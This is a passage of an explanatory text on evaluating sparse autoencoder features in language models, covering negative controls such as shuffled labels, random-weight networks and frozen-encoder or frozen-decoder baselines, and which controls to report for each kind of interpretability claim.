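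Conclusions can also change with the details of the data. In Chanin's tests, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the planted data. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK again did best and Matryoshka SAEs worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs did best of the five types they tested. However, they didn't test TopK, and they used different settings and a different measure of recovery. A procedure should therefore pass on several planted datasets before anyone relies on it.

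Researchers could make the test more realistic by adding a known direction to a real model's activations wherever annotators have marked a date, then training an SAE on the result. They would know exactly where they had added the feature, and it would sit among the model's own features.

### Shuffled labels and swapped partners

The easiest negative control is to shuffle the labels while keeping the activations. This preserves the base rate but makes the labels unrelated to the text, so precision should fall to about the base rate. If it stays well above that, the procedure probably chooses the feature or the threshold using the same text it scores.

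Researchers should therefore repeat the entire search on shuffled labels. In the earlier example with 200 texts and 16,384 unrelated features, this would show that the best match reaches about 64 percent agreement by luck. If k of n shuffled runs score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the original labels, p is 0.001. Swapping labels between whole documents of similar length is better than shuffling them token by token, because labels tend to cluster within documents and breaking up the clusters makes chance matches look rarer than they are.

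Shuffled labels are a weak control. A feature that fires on every number would match date labels far better than shuffled ones, so a better match with the date labels shows only that the feature is related to dates. Harder controls test the feature against labels for a neighboring concept, such as fractions, or against another feature's description.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) shows why swapping is useful. The paper matches features between SAEs trained from different random starting points on image models, and tests whether the effect of ablating one feature carries over to its partner. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs passed. When the researchers swapped partners among the features, none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed. Random matching would therefore have produced almost no passes, so even the lowest pass rate, 11 percent, is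 better than it looks alone.

### Networks with random weights

Features reflect the text as well as the model, so some would look meaningful even if the model had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training the model creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

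Automated interpretability scores also separated the trained one-layer model from the random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that this difference shrinks in larger models. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random counterpart:

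- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random values of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token) left in place

A stricter control gave the trained model a fresh random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so a repeated token never had the same embedding. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones where the feature fires. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the stricter control were close to chance. The scoring method therefore rejected features with no consistent relation to the text, but it could not show whether training had produced the others.

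One explanation is that a random network preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose an activation vector is **x** = D**z** + **ε**, where **z** is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, D holds the concepts' directions, and **ε** is noise. A random layer that multiplies **x** by a matrix W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z** + W**ε**

Only the directions have changed, not the list **z**, so an SAE can search for the new directions. Real layers aren't this simple, but Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern when they passed toy data through a small random network with a nonlinear step. In other toy experiments, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

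They also used entropy to measure how a feature's total activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so each feature's activation stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens.

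A reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* explains the similar scores by noting that a language model can easily describe a feature that fires on one token and predict where it will fire. The entropy results support this explanation. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

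### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. One baseline froze the decoder. Another, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A third froze the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

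According to their summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In causal editing, researchers change feature values to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

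| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The figures in the summary come from different baselines, and none of the three did well on everything. Guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 in causal editing, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score of an edit with no effect. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained no variance and still scored 0.485 in causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Two models were tested at three layers, with only three training runs of each SAE and baseline.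 Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder came closest, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A tighter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31. With that limit, the scores for sparse probing and causal editing were 0.64 and 0.68, so directions that training had changed much less still scored fairly high.

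The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for an interpretation of when a feature fires. The other two baselines train their encoders freely, so training can still shape when their features fire even if the features' directions stay random. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 in interpretability, while the average for fully trained SAEs was 0.90. Random firing patterns are therefore much less interpretable on average than trained ones, although some score highly.

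Annotated labels may separate trained from untrained SAEs better than the usual scores. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features in image models with attributes that people had marked. Only two of the measures they tried reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. One was the match with the annotations, and the other was whether the matched features responded correctly when a single attribute of an image changed. They also found that larger SAEs match more labels by luck, because there are more features to choose from. To correct for this, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE:

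Adjusted score = score of the trained SAE − score of the untrained SAE

Average scores also don't show whether another training run would find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 1 to 10 percent of the usual data. Many standard scores stayed near those of the full-data SAE. But in one setting, when an SAE was trained on 1 percent of the data, only 2 percent of its features closely matched a feature of the full-data SAE. With 10 percent of the data, 29 percent of features did.

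### What a random match means for one interpretation

These results don't make a well-tested interpretation false. If a feature in a random network fires on every "span" and nowhere else, "fires on 'span'" is a correct description and should score perfectly against accurate labels. But that score doesn't show that the model learned to recognize "span" during training, because a random network gives the same token the same embedding each time, which is enough for an SAE to find a feature for it.

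To support a claim that a model learned a concept, a researcher needs to test for the same concept in a random network, as Karvonen and colleagues did for chess. Their feature for being in check scored much higher than its counterpart in the random network, but their feature for having a queen scored only slightly higher, so only the first comparison suggests that training made a large difference.

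The choice of random network also matters. Trained embeddings may already place weekday names near each other, so a network that keeps these embeddings but has random later layers could still have a weekday feature. Comparing the trained model with this network shows whether the trained later layers added anything. Testing whether training mattered at all requires a network whose embeddings are also random.

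An interpretation can match a random feature from a frozen encoder because the language model underneath is fully trained. If many parts of a layer carry information about whether a text is in French, some of the encoder's tens of thousands of random features will probably track it, so "fires on French text" could be true of one of them. The match would show that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses that particular feature.

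The random baselines are a more serious problem for an interpretation when its only support is a test that random features often pass. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. Random negatives are easy to tell apart from the activating texts, so vague descriptions can pass. An interpretation has much stronger support if it also holds up when tested on near misses and has good recall on independent labels, provided the procedure rejects the negative controls.

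### Controls to report

The right controls depend on the claim.

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on dates | An artificial date feature with known errors, shuffled labels, labels for fractions and other near misses |
| A search found the best feature for dates | The same search on shuffled labels and in an untrained SAE of the same size |
| Training the model produced the date feature | The best date feature in a network with random weights, with and without the trained embeddings |
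| Training the SAE produced the date feature | The best date feature in SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder |

Every control should use the same text, labels and settings as the main test. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training baselines from several random starting points and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Papers should give the control's score next to the feature's, because an F1 of 0.8 means much less if a random network reaches 0.75.

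It also helps to decide in advance which results would change the conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to find corresponding items, such as mathematical statements in different formal languages. The researchers planned to compare the SAE with a random one of the same size and sparsity. They would keep the title if the trained SAE was significantly better on at least 12 of 16 tasks, and describe the contribution differently if the random one did about as well on at least 8. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of the 17 comparisons they eventually made.
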